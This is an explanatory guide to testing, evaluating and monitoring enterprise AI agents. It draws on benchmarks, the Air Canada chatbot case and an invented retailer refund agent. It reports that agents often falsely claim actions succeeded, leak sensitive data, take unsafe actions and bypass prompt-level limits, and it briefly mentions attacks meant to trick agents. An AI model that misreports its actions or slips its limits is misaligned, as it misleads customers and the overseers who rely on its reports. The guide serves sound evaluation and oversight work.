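# Testing, evaluating and monitoring generative AI agents in an enterprise

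## What an enterprise AI agent is and what the framework does

An enterprise AI agent is a generative AI model inside software that lets it plan steps, use a company's other computer systems and act in them on someone's behalf. Companies use agents for tasks such as answering customers, updating sales records and sorting requests to the IT department. A framework for testing, evaluating and monitoring agents is a company's standing process for deciding what each agent must and must not do, checking that it complies, releasing it, watching it in use and stepping in when it fails. The framework covers both agents the company built and agents it bought. In either case, the company using the agent is its deployer, and customers will bring their complaints to that company.

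Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed, exact definition of an agent. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The ability to act changes the risk. A chatbot that only writes replies can mislead a customer, but an agent can also pay out money, delete a record or send private data to the wrong person before anyone at the company has looked.

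Current models often make such mistakes in situations that encourage them. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) simulated companies with ten widely used business systems and gave 19 models 41 ordinary-looking office tasks, each with some feature that could lead an agent to make a mistake. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, such as a false claim about an action or a disclosure of sensitive data. Even the four best models committed violations in 22 to 24% of their runs. Because every task included such a feature, these rates do not estimate how often agents make mistakes in normal work, but they are good evidence that a company still needs to check its agents even if it buys the best model.

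One example is a retailer whose customer-service agent handles 40,000 conversations and makes 10,000 refund decisions a month. The agent issues refunds of up to $100 itself and passes larger ones to a person. The retailer, the agent and all figures about them are invented.

### The parts of an agent

An enterprise AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations of the text it receives. The model can only write a request for an action, such as a refund, and the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, determines what happens to that request. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the model's proposals from the actions the harness executes, because one proposal may lead to several actions or to none. The harness also selects the model's input, keeps track of earlier steps, handles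 errors and determines when to stop.

The model follows plain-language instructions that set out the agent's role and limits. It also needs the company's documents, because its training did not include the retailer's refund policy. The common solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the company's files and gives the model the relevant passages along with the customer's question. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that this can fail at two points. The search may fetch the wrong document, such as last year's refund policy, or the model may ignore the right one, and a correct answer does not prove that the search worked.

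Memory holds information from earlier in the conversation or from previous ones. Tools are functions the agent uses to reach other systems. A tool call is one request to such a system, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Permissions determine which data and tools the agent may use, and whether it may change records or only read them. A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks or alters an input, an output or a tool call.

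The retailer could put its $100 limit in more than one of these places, and the choice affects what it has to test. If the limit is only in the instructions, the retailer must measure how reliably the model follows it. If the payment system rejects any refund over $100 that a person hasn't approved, the retailer must check that the rejection works, which is much easier. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" limits in its prompt.

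IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it can do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to act. Giving the refund agent a tool for changing delivery addresses would widen its action-space. Raising the limit from $100 to $500 would increase its autonomy. Each change would require different new tests.

### One run and its trace

A trace records the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and final outcome of one run in time order. If a customer writes to the retailer that a $60 kettle arrived broken, that message is one of the inputs.

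| Step | What happens | What the trace stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's message arrives | Time, text, versions of the agent, model and instructions |
| 2 | The software fetches the refund policy | Document name, version and the passage the model received |
| 3 | The model requests the order's details | Tool name and order number |
| 4 | The order system responds | Price, delivery date and payment card |
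| 5 | The model proposes a $60 refund | Tool name, amount and destination card |
| 6 | A guardrail checks the amount and the card | Rules applied and the verdict |
| 7 | The payment system processes the refund | Confirmation number or error |
| 8 | The agent replies to the customer | Full text of the reply |
| 9 | The run ends | Final state of the order and refund records |

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) includes a sample time-stamped record of a support agent that receives a refund question, reads a policy file and replies that the order is outside the 14-day window. Another sample record stores a cryptographic fingerprint of a policy document, so that a reviewer can later establish exactly which text was in force.

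The steps in the middle of a trace matter as much as the final result. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a run from a simulated shop in which a customer returned a tablet and wanted the refund on a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. A policy check rejected the agent's refund request and returned the reason, and the agent corrected itself. The final records were right, and only the conversation shows that the agent had already promised the customer a refund to the wrong card.

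*CXBench* (2026), a set of customer-service tests in regulated industries, makes the same point with two traces that end in identical business records. Both pass a check of those records, although the agent may also have been required to explain the customer's rights or obtain authorization before acting.

The opposite failure is a reply that claims success when the task was not done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database may hold no reservation. False claims about actions or records were the most common violation Sadon and colleagues found, in 290 runs. Typically, the system refused a change, and the model then told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. A grader (the rule, person or AI model that scores a run) therefore needs the agent's reply, the steps it took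 and the state of the company's records.

### Testing, evaluation and the related terms

Official bodies define testing and evaluation differently. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats testing as one way of doing evaluation. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the AI model inside it. The two documents define verification and validation in largely the same way. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public, in the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for definitions of all four terms.

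This disagreement can cause misunderstandings in a purchase. A supplier that follows the British usage may report a completed "evaluation" of the model alone, while a buyer used to NIST's terms assumes it covers the whole agent. NIST's usage suits a deployer better because it allows for evidence that doesn't come from tests, such as customer interviews. The table follows NIST's usage for the first four terms.

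| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging, by a documented method, how far an agent meets stated criteria | Weighing test scores, expert reviews and customers' comments |
| Testing | Measuring something by a specified, repeatable procedure | Running a fixed set of refund requests and counting correct decisions |
| Verification | Checking the agent against its written specification | Confirming that refunds above $100 always go to a person |
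| Validation | Checking that the agent serves its intended use | Finding out whether customers with broken goods get the right result |
| Monitoring | Collecting and examining evidence while the agent is in use | Following refund errors and complaints week by week |
| Assurance | Giving others justified confidence through evidence they can check | Showing the finance director the results and the known limits |

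An agent can pass verification but fail validation. If the specification doesn't cover customers who return one item from a discounted bundle, the refund agent may meet every requirement and still pay those customers the wrong amount.

### What "responsible" adds

Ordinary software quality concerns whether a product works correctly, quickly and reliably. Responsible use adds requirements about the people the agent affects. Fairness means that two customers with the same broken kettle get the same decision whatever their names or first languages. An agent can be accurate overall and still be unfair if its few wrong refusals fall mostly on one group. Safety covers harm to people and property. If a customer writes that a heater caught fire, a prompt and correct refund is not enough unless someone at the company also learns about the fire. Privacy requires the agent to keep one customer's order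 history from another, and security requires it to resist messages written to trick it into paying. Transparency means that the customer can learn why the agent refused a refund and that a reviewer can trace how it reached that decision. Accountability means that a particular person or team is responsible for the result.

These properties need to be measured separately, because doing the task well does not guarantee them. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workplaces, the model with the highest task success (Anthropic's Opus, at 63%) also tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, at 23%. GPT-5.4 completed 53% of its tasks and had an unsafe action rate of 7%. An agent that commits few violations may also do its task poorly. In the tests by Sadon and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it did its task correctly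 in only 30 of 123 runs, the fewest of any model.

Air Canada has already had to pay because it was held accountable for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied for the difference, but did not get it.

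In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. A small-claims decision from one province does not settle the law elsewhere, but the reasoning is instructive. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company with records of its tests, and of what it did about the failures, would at least have had evidence to offer. Air Canada's chatbot only gave advice, whereas the retailer's agent pays out money.

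### Why a good model score does not settle the matter

Model developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks help a company choose a model, as Badagi and colleagues accept, but they do not measure how the model behaves with the company's own data and rules. *APTBench* (2025) found that models' scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics did not predict well how they scored as agents, including in a simulated retail service.

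Average scores also hide differences between types of task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, two models tied at 64.32% overall. One of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, succeeded on 81% of retail tasks but only 32% of customer-support tasks, while the other's weakness was spread more evenly. A retailer that wants a support agent would learn little from the overall score.

An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. In *ClawsBench*, adding task guides and a set of standing instructions raised the task success of every model run in one harness, from 0–8% to 39–63%. Zhang and colleagues ran several models in four harnesses, in a study of 52,168 runs, and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the task. Small technical details can also matter. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a Llama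 model that ignored the results of its tool calls behind one gateway (the software that passes requests to the model) but used them behind another, because of the way its input template formatted certain messages.

An agent's performance also depends on the systems it connects to. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents that worked through predefined tools succeeded on 11.5–18.5% of tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for workplace requests, and on 45–49% in GitLab, a platform for software development, with the same models and nearly the same number of tools (83 and 81). Many of the ServiceNow tasks needed actions that the available tools did not support, a problem that a better model would not fix. Company systems also contradict each other. Sadon and colleagues planted chat messages about a support ticket being reopened, although the ticket system listed it as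 solved, and 16 of the 19 models reported the ticket as open.

An agent's permissions can determine whether a weakness in its model leads to a loss. If an agent wrongly requests a $5,000 refund, the request does no damage if the payment system rejects it. But the agent must then tell the customer the truth, and a test in which every tool call succeeds doesn't check whether it does. On security, NIST similarly warns that an organisation that examines only the model leaves out the infrastructure around it.

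An agent can produce different outputs from the same input, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that it works reliably. Its behaviour can also change when the supplier updates the model, even if the company changes nothing.

Model scores are still useful. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing models under identical conditions serves a different purpose from comparing complete agents. A deployer needs to know how the complete agent performs. For the same reason, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation had outside specialists test whole applications, as it explains in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

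### The framework as a loop

The model, the company's documents and the customers all change, so the results of tests run before launch go out of date. Badagi and colleagues argue for continuous evaluation, and IMDA wants companies to revisit their original risk assessment when monitoring reveals something unexpected. The framework therefore works as a loop, in which each stage uses the results of the previous one.

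| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The agent's purpose, possible harms, company policy, law, the needs of those who rely on it | A list of what the agent must and must not do; a risk tier, which sets how much testing and approval it needs; pass marks, the scores it must reach |
| Tests | Requirements, past cases, known failures | Test cases, each with starting conditions and a definition of success, and a safe place to run them |
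| Scores | Traces of the test runs, judged by graders | Results for each requirement and a list of failures |
| Release | Scores, pass marks, known limits | A decision to release, restrict or hold back the agent, and an evidence record that links this version to its tests and approvers |
| Monitoring | Traces from live use, complaints, corrections by staff | Alerts, trends and confirmed failures |
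| Correction | Failures and their traces | A changed agent, new test cases and, where needed, new requirements |

Suppose monitoring at the retailer finds that some customers received a refund confirmation but never got the money. The traces show that the payment system returned an error at step 7 and that the agent sent its usual confirmation anyway. The team changes the software so that no confirmation goes out without a confirmation number from the payment system. It adds the failed conversations to the test cases and reruns the older tests to check that the fix has not broken anything else. Nobody had thought to state that the agent must not tell a customer a refund has gone through until it has, so the team adds this to the written requirements.

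## Starting at the beginning of development and earning stakeholders' trust

The retailer discovered that it was missing a rule about refund confirmations only after some customers had gone without their money. Someone from the refund desk could probably have supplied the rule before launch, because people who use a payment system all day know that it sometimes returns errors. The main reason to begin evaluating an agent before anyone builds it is that the company already has this kind of knowledge, and using it takes little work at that stage because nothing has to be rebuilt.

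*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes a project that skipped this work. A large private firm built an AI tool for tagging business documents. One of the project's leaders said this was largely because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. Nobody properly consulted the future users, and a designer on the team said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The tool got a poor reception in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

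Late testing can also find real problems that then go unfixed. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built on large language models. One data scientist said that when bad results arrive near the end, colleagues release the product and promise to deal with the problem later. The faults then stay because nobody will pay to fix them.

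### The first weeks

A project should begin with an entry in the company's register of agents. For the refund agent, the entry lists its purpose, its model and supplier, the systems and data it can reach, and its owner. The owner is one person on the business side who is accountable for what the agent does, in this case the head of customer service. A written record matters partly because people leave. In a public agency that Kim and colleagues studied, three successive teams had worked on a tool for allocating housing assistance, and one user struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

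The owner then brings together the people the agent will affect. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) comes from the team behind Assist, an AI tool for communications staff across the UK government. Its process starts with a working group of technical and non-technical people, who hold a "pre-mortem" in which they imagine that the rollout has failed and work out how. At the retailer, a refund clerk might describe customers who learn that mentioning a lawyer gets them a refund. Participants in the AI Verify Foundation's testing pilot also wanted business leaders, subject experts and compliance teams to take part in testing alongside developers.

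Next, the group writes down what the agent must and must not do. This is harder than it sounds, because people use the same words for different things. One of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed called a meeting to settle what the team was evaluating. The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. They chose "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer, partly for the poor reason that it was the measure colleagues "were rejecting the least".

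Another interviewee used a better method, starting from the events a company wants to prevent. The retailer doesn't want customers to lose money it owes them. Working back from that event would have led the group to the missing rule about refund confirmations, and to a test for it in which they make the payment system return an error and read the agent's reply. If every test is tied to a requirement like this, a failed test shows which requirement the agent broke.

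It can be hard to write requirements for an agent that no one has seen working. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees had trouble deciding what to measure or what counted as good, and one said she didn't know "what good looks like" before release. Qualities such as tone are hard to specify in advance because people often recognise them only when they see them. Requirements for refund decisions are much easier to write because the retailer already has a written policy and a record of past cases. For other requirements, the team can try out a rough prototype. One interviewee deliberately showed colleagues an imperfect one so that they would see the errors and think about safeguards. The first list of requirements will change, so it needs a date and a version number.

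The retailer should also collect its first test cases before it builds the agent. Experienced refund staff can supply cases such as a broken kettle, a tablet paid for with a gift card, and a single item from a discounted bundle, and write the right decision beside each. If two of them disagree about a case, the policy is unclear, and the retailer learns this before an agent applies the policy to thousands of customers.

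All this takes staff time and delays the launch, and managers may object. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found many reports of leaders resisting responsible AI work when it cost money or held up a release. Kim and colleagues argue that problems found early are usually cheaper to fix, and that assurance may be most valuable at the start when resources are short. But their evidence of a saving is mainly the abandoned tagging tool, a single case with no comparison. A sensible compromise is to let the agent's risk tier set the amount of early work, so an agent that drafts meeting notes may need one afternoon.

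Finally, the group agrees on who may stop a release and on what grounds. A researcher told van der Maden and colleagues that nobody answered when she asked whether her company would withdraw its product over bad scores. Settling this before there are any scores is better, because people with a launch date and a disappointing result have a strong incentive to reinterpret the result.

### What each group fears, knows and needs

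The groups around the refund agent have different worries, and one test report won't answer all of them.

| Group | What it fears | What it contributes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | An agent that loses money or customers | Purpose, budget, decisions on trade-offs | Correct and incorrect decisions, their cost, known limits |
| Developers | Vague demands that change after they have built the agent | Knowledge of what is feasible, fixes | Failed cases with full traces |
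| Subject experts | An agent that misapplies the refund policy | Difficult past cases and the right decisions | Results on cases they chose themselves |
| Risk and legal staff | Promises or refusals that break the law | Legal duties, forbidden actions | A test result for each duty, and the name of each approver |
| Security staff | Messages that trick the agent into paying | Methods of attack, limits on permissions | Results of attempted attacks, proof that system limits hold |
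| Employees who will work with the agent | Losing their jobs, harder work, blame for its mistakes | Knowledge of exceptions, daily corrections | Plans for their roles, workload figures, responses to their reports |
| Customers | A wrong refusal with nobody to appeal to | Complaints, trial conversations | A clear reason for each decision and a way to reach a person |

Accuracy figures do little to earn employees' trust. Government Communications give the invented example of Marco, whose employer automates all his easy tasks. Those tasks had given him a rest from the difficult ones, and without them he becomes tired and less productive. The same could happen to the refund clerks if the agent takes the simple refunds and leaves them with angry customers and disputed claims all day. The retailer would need to track the clerks' workload to notice this.

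The company also depends on these employees to evaluate the agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams that year, reports that 74% of the deployed agents relied mainly on people to check their work. Clerks who resent the agent, or who lack the time and authority to overrule it, will check its work poorly.

Developers can't stand in for customers either. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, in which the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did.

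A responsibility matrix assigns duties to the listed groups. Kim and colleagues made one that maps six roles to the stages of development, but left the cells blank because responsibilities differ between systems. The retailer's version, invented like the rest of the example, could look like this.

| Task | Business owner | Developers | Subject experts | Risk and legal | Security | Refund clerks | Customers |
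|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the agent | L | W | – | I | I | I | – |
| Agree requirements | L | W | W | W | W | A | A |
| Draft first test cases | I | W | L | A | W | W | A |
| Build and fix the agent | I | L | A | I | A | A | – |
| Decide on release | L | A | A | S | S | A | I |
| Switch off the live agent | L | W | I | S | S | S | I |

*L = leads and answers for the result; W = does part of the work; A = advises; S = may stop the release or the agent without anyone else's approval; I = receives the result; – = no part.*

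The clerks can switch off the live agent because they will often be the first to see it go wrong. Customers only advise, and a company could easily treat their advice as a formality. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies mostly heard from users indirectly, through staff such as user researchers, and usually after finishing the core features. A company can check whether its consultation was for show by recording who proposed each requirement and test case, and why the group rejected any proposals. The consultation changed nothing if none of the adopted requirements or test cases came from a clerk or a customer.

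How the company phrases its questions also affects how much stakeholders can tell it. A user of the housing tool told Kim and colleagues that they doubted they had been any help, because the assurance questions were so far from how they usually think. Refund clerks will have more to say if asked about the worst refund they handled last month than if asked about a "value proposition".

### The UK government's testing framework

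The UK's Cross-Government Testing Community has developed a similar process for public bodies. Its framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, grew out of a workshop in March 2025, and a test version followed in June, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's blog post *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). Working groups reviewed the draft. The framework therefore reflects the recommendations of experienced testers, which are useful but weaker evidence than a comparison of projects that did and did not follow it.

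Its 11 principles are mostly instructions to testers. Testers should test under realistic conditions, examine the quality and diversity of the data, and check how a system behaves when it runs unattended. They should retest after every change and put the most effort into the riskiest systems. People should be able to explain, or at least interpret, a system's decisions. Testers should treat ethical harms as risks to test for, look for unintended behaviour, and check that the system fails safely. They should measure speed and capacity as well as accuracy. The last principle is to build quality in from the start.

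The framework's "continuous defensive assurance model" spreads this work over seven phases:

1. **Planning and design.** The team lists the risks and legal requirements, assesses the likely impact on people and sets target values for performance. The retailer's first weeks belong here.
2. **Data collection and preparation.** The team documents where its data came from and looks for errors, gaps and missing scenarios. The retailer would check its policy documents and past refund cases.
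3. **Model development and training.** Developers test the model on data it hasn't seen and compare error rates between groups of people. A company that buys its model would work on the instructions and tools instead.
4. **Validation and verification.** Testers try the whole system in normal and adverse conditions and report the results for each quality, such as fairness or security. They then recommend release, release with conditions or more work.
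5. **Operational readiness.** Staff confirm that they can overrule the system, shut it down and undo its actions. They also prepare to measure how often people overrule it and how long a shutdown takes.
6. **Deployment.** The team repeats key checks in the live environment and files the approvals.
7. **Monitoring.** The team follows performance, drift and incidents, reruns tests, and eventually plans the system's retirement.

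In each phase, teams draw their tests from nine modules: data and inputs, functions, bias and fairness, explainability, robustness and attacks, speed and efficiency, integration with other systems, user acceptance and ethical review, and monitoring. They choose modules based on the type of system and its risk. The refund agent would need thorough attack and integration testing because it pays out money through another system, but a half-second delay in its replies would matter little.

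The framework describes user acceptance and ethical review as the final check before deployment. A retailer that waited until then to show the agent to its clerks would repeat the mistake made with the tagging tool.

### An assurance process for outsiders

A team that tests its own agent has a stake in the result. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a process for assessors from outside the team. They set themselves five requirements: to examine both how people built a system and what it produces, cover every stage and affected group, give clear instructions, end in concrete recommendations, and test the process itself.

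The assessor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. The responsibility matrix helps the assessor decide which stages to ask each of them about in interviews. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades the process and the outcome separately for each aspect of the project, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team that never considered how people do the task today gets the lowest process grade for organisational fit. The final report includes a grade for the whole system and recommended improvements.

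The researchers tried the process on the tagging tool, with four interviews, and the housing tool, with seven. They also presented it to six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance. The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model alone would probably have missed, such as the pressure from leaders behind the tagging tool. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. The specialists generally found the process comprehensive and easy to learn, though one thought it too general, and three said that projects using another company's model would need different roles or stages.

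These are early results. The researchers ran both trials themselves on completed work and did not collect data on the systems' outcomes, so half of the design remains largely untested. The specialists judged the design after a ten-minute presentation. Adoption may be the bigger problem, since a lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. A retailer could still have someone from another department ask the interview questions, which is less independent but much easier to arrange.

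### Does early evaluation build trust?

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, such as how often it makes the right decision. Trust is warranted when it matches the agent's trustworthiness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) calls this match calibration and stresses that more trust is not always better. A finance director who relies on the refund agent for discounted bundles trusts it too much, because it gets those wrong. The agent almost never gets simple refunds wrong, so a clerk who rechecks every one of them trusts it too little.

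Early evaluation could plausibly help in three ways. If the clerks and developers agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, they won't argue about it after an incident. If the team publishes the agent's limits, people know when to be careful. The team can also make promises specific enough for others to check, rather than promising that "the agent is reliable". For example, anyone with access to the refund records can check that a person approved every refund over $100.

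Experiments only partly support this account. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to each judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Some participants were told beforehand that a small change to a photo, such as a rotation, could greatly alter the AI's assessment. This warning affected the calibration of people's ratings of individual assessments, but not of their overall trust in the system. Which cases participants saw explained far more of the differences in calibration than what they were told beforehand, and calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases.

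In one study, neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof raised people's trust in an automated financial adviser. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance of up to €100,000 through a financial adviser. Some had an automated adviser with no stated checks, some had one with a certificate from a well-known German testing body, and some had one with a mathematical proof that it followed their preferences. Their average trust was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5 respectively, and the differences were not significant. People given the proof felt they understood their adviser better than people given no stated checks, but they did not trust it more. Trust changed substantially after people learned whether their investment had gained or lost money.

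Both experiments put members of the public in brief, artificial situations, so they can't show how a finance director responds to months of test results, but they cast doubt on whether a report or a seal earns much trust by itself. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies' internal work is fragile and does not automatically produce public trust, and proposes independent certification to complement that work and regulation. The paper has a good point about fragility, since Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft closed an ethics division. Certification may give people better grounds for trust even if customers ignore it, but it can also mislead them. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal for a website's business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products.

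Research inside companies provides little evidence of cause and effect. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe improvised work by individual enthusiasts, while later ones report dedicated roles, regular fairness tests and better documentation. Yet more than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners also feared that responsible AI work was turning into box-ticking, and some studies describe companies using fairness tools mainly for public relations.

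The claim that early evaluation builds trust is therefore plausible but unproven. The experiments suggest that an agent's results affect trust more than descriptions of its quality do, so early evaluation probably helps most by improving the agent and letting people see how it performs. The retailer could let its clerks try each early version on their own difficult cases, show them which failures the developers have fixed, and record its promises and whether each one held. Some clerks may end up trusting the agent less, which would be justified if it still gets bundles wrong.

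## Choosing risks, measures and pass marks

After the first weeks, the retailer has a list of what its refund agent must and must not do. It still has to decide how thoroughly to test each item and what result is good enough. It can do this in five steps: list what the agent can read and change, work out the possible harms and who would bear them, assign a risk tier, turn each risk into a measure, and set a pass mark for each measure before anyone sees a result.

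### Access and possible harms

The team starts with access because an agent can only misuse the data and tools it has. For example, it can't disclose payment records it can't open. In this invented example, the refund agent's list might look like this:

| What the agent can do | What could go wrong | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' messages | A message tricks it into paying | The retailer |
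| Read order and payment records | It shows one customer's data to another | The customer whose data it discloses |
| Read the refund policy | It misstates a customer's rights | The customer |
| Issue refunds of up to $100 | It pays the wrong amount or the wrong card | The retailer or the customer |
| Refuse a refund | It turns away someone with a valid claim | The customer |
| Pass a case to a person | It passes on too many cases, or misses a report of a dangerous product | The refund clerks, or anyone near the product |

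The third column matters because the retailer keeps the savings from the agent, while customers bear several of the harms.

A published checklist can help the team find harms it has missed. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts written to override the application's safeguards. Under the kit, the company first identifies the relevant risks, decides how much testing they need and sets thresholds. It then tests the application's outputs, followed by its components, such as the document search or the filters. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix.

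IMDA wrote the kit for applications that produce text, such as question-answering and summarising tools, and leaves agents to future versions. The kit's five risks do not include mistaken actions, such as sending a refund to the wrong card. A company also needs the access list, because with the kit alone it would test its agent's text but could overlook its actions.

The AI Verify Foundation found that companies in its testing pilot narrowed down their risks in two ways. Standard Chartered, a bank, started from a comprehensive catalogue of AI risks and rated how important each was for its own application. Changi Airport started from what mattered to the airport and the people its chatbot would affect, without looking at regulations first. Starting from a catalogue is more reassuring where regulators are likely to ask questions. Starting from the company's own concerns is often faster, but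 the company may later have to justify what it left out. The retailer, which began with its clerks' worst cases, could check a catalogue afterwards for risks it had missed.

### Risk tiers

Testing every agent as thoroughly as the refund agent would waste time and encourage teams to avoid the process. A company therefore matches the amount of testing to each agent's risk tier. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) calculates that amount from two scales.

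The autonomy scale runs from A0 to A4. An A0 system answers questions, and an A1 system drafts text with citations for a person to edit. An A2 system uses tools to find information or check rules. An A3 agent works through several steps but stops at checkpoints for a person. An A4 agent acts on other systems within set limits, and people review its actions afterwards.

The consequence scale runs from C1 to C4. Errors at C1 stay inside the company and are easy to reverse. At C2 they can influence someone's judgement, at C3 they alter records or decisions, and at C4 they can cause regulatory, customer or financial harm.

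The "evaluation intensity" E is the average of the two numbers, rounded up:

E = ⌈(autonomy + consequence) / 2⌉

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **A1** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **A2** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **A3** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **A4** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

At level 1, graders check the accuracy of at least 100 units, such as sentences or completed tasks. Level 2 adds a check that graders agree, margins of error, and at least two runs of every task. Level 3 adds a measure of how often the system succeeds every time when it attempts a task four or more times, a limit on the cost of each successful task, and a trace of every run. Level 4 adds deliberate attacks, independent validation, and monitoring while the system is in use.

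The refund agent pays small refunds without asking anyone (A4), and its mistakes cost money (C4), so it gets level 4. An agent that drafts internal meeting notes for someone to correct (A1, C1) gets level 1.

A weakness of the formula is that low autonomy can offset severe harm. Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions, but its errors could cost customers money. As an A0 system with C4 consequences, it would get level 2, which requires neither testing with attacks nor monitoring. A company can correct this by setting a minimum requirement, such as monitoring every C4 system whatever its autonomy. There is also no evidence yet that these levels catch the failures they should. Ali and colleagues tried their framework on three workflows at a large international bank, none above A2, and say they have not yet used the part designed for agents.

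### From risk to measure

A risk such as "the agent is unhelpful" is too vague to test, so the team needs something a grader can count. Changi Airport worried that its chatbot would turn away legitimate questions, so its testers measured the percentage of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, was concerned about bias and compared outcomes by sex, race and the two combined. Tookitaki's assistant helps staff investigate possible money laundering, and testers checked whether its write-ups included the correct amounts, dates and names.

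Measures with familiar names can still be ambiguous. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean either that the source documents support an answer or only that they don't contradict it. If the refund agent promises that the money will arrive within three days and the policy doesn't mention timing, the answer is faithful only in the second sense. The foundation therefore wants subject experts to approve both the definition of a measure and the way testers apply it.

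A single measure can also reward bad behaviour. If the retailer counted only wrong payments, an agent could get an excellent score by refusing every doubtful claim, so the retailer needs to count wrong refusals too. Ali and colleagues use a similar pair of measures for drafted documents: the share of essential points that a draft includes, and the share of its sentences that are irrelevant. A system that writes down everything it can find to cover the essential points will do badly on the second measure.

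When a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure, a general problem known as Goodhart's law. According to *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework applies this law to AI evaluation and recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

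The draft contains no standard list of tests. It has four stages instead:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The company states its objectives and plans the evaluation around them. The retailer might want to know whether customers with valid claims get the right amount.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure and builds the assessment.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the assessment and collects the data.
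4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision it has to make.

NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. The company tests its system using "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the refund agent, an Event could be a simulated day of customer conversations, and a Tool could be a script that compares each payment with the order. Together they could supply data for a Block on payment accuracy. The draft includes an example assessment and guidance on running one.

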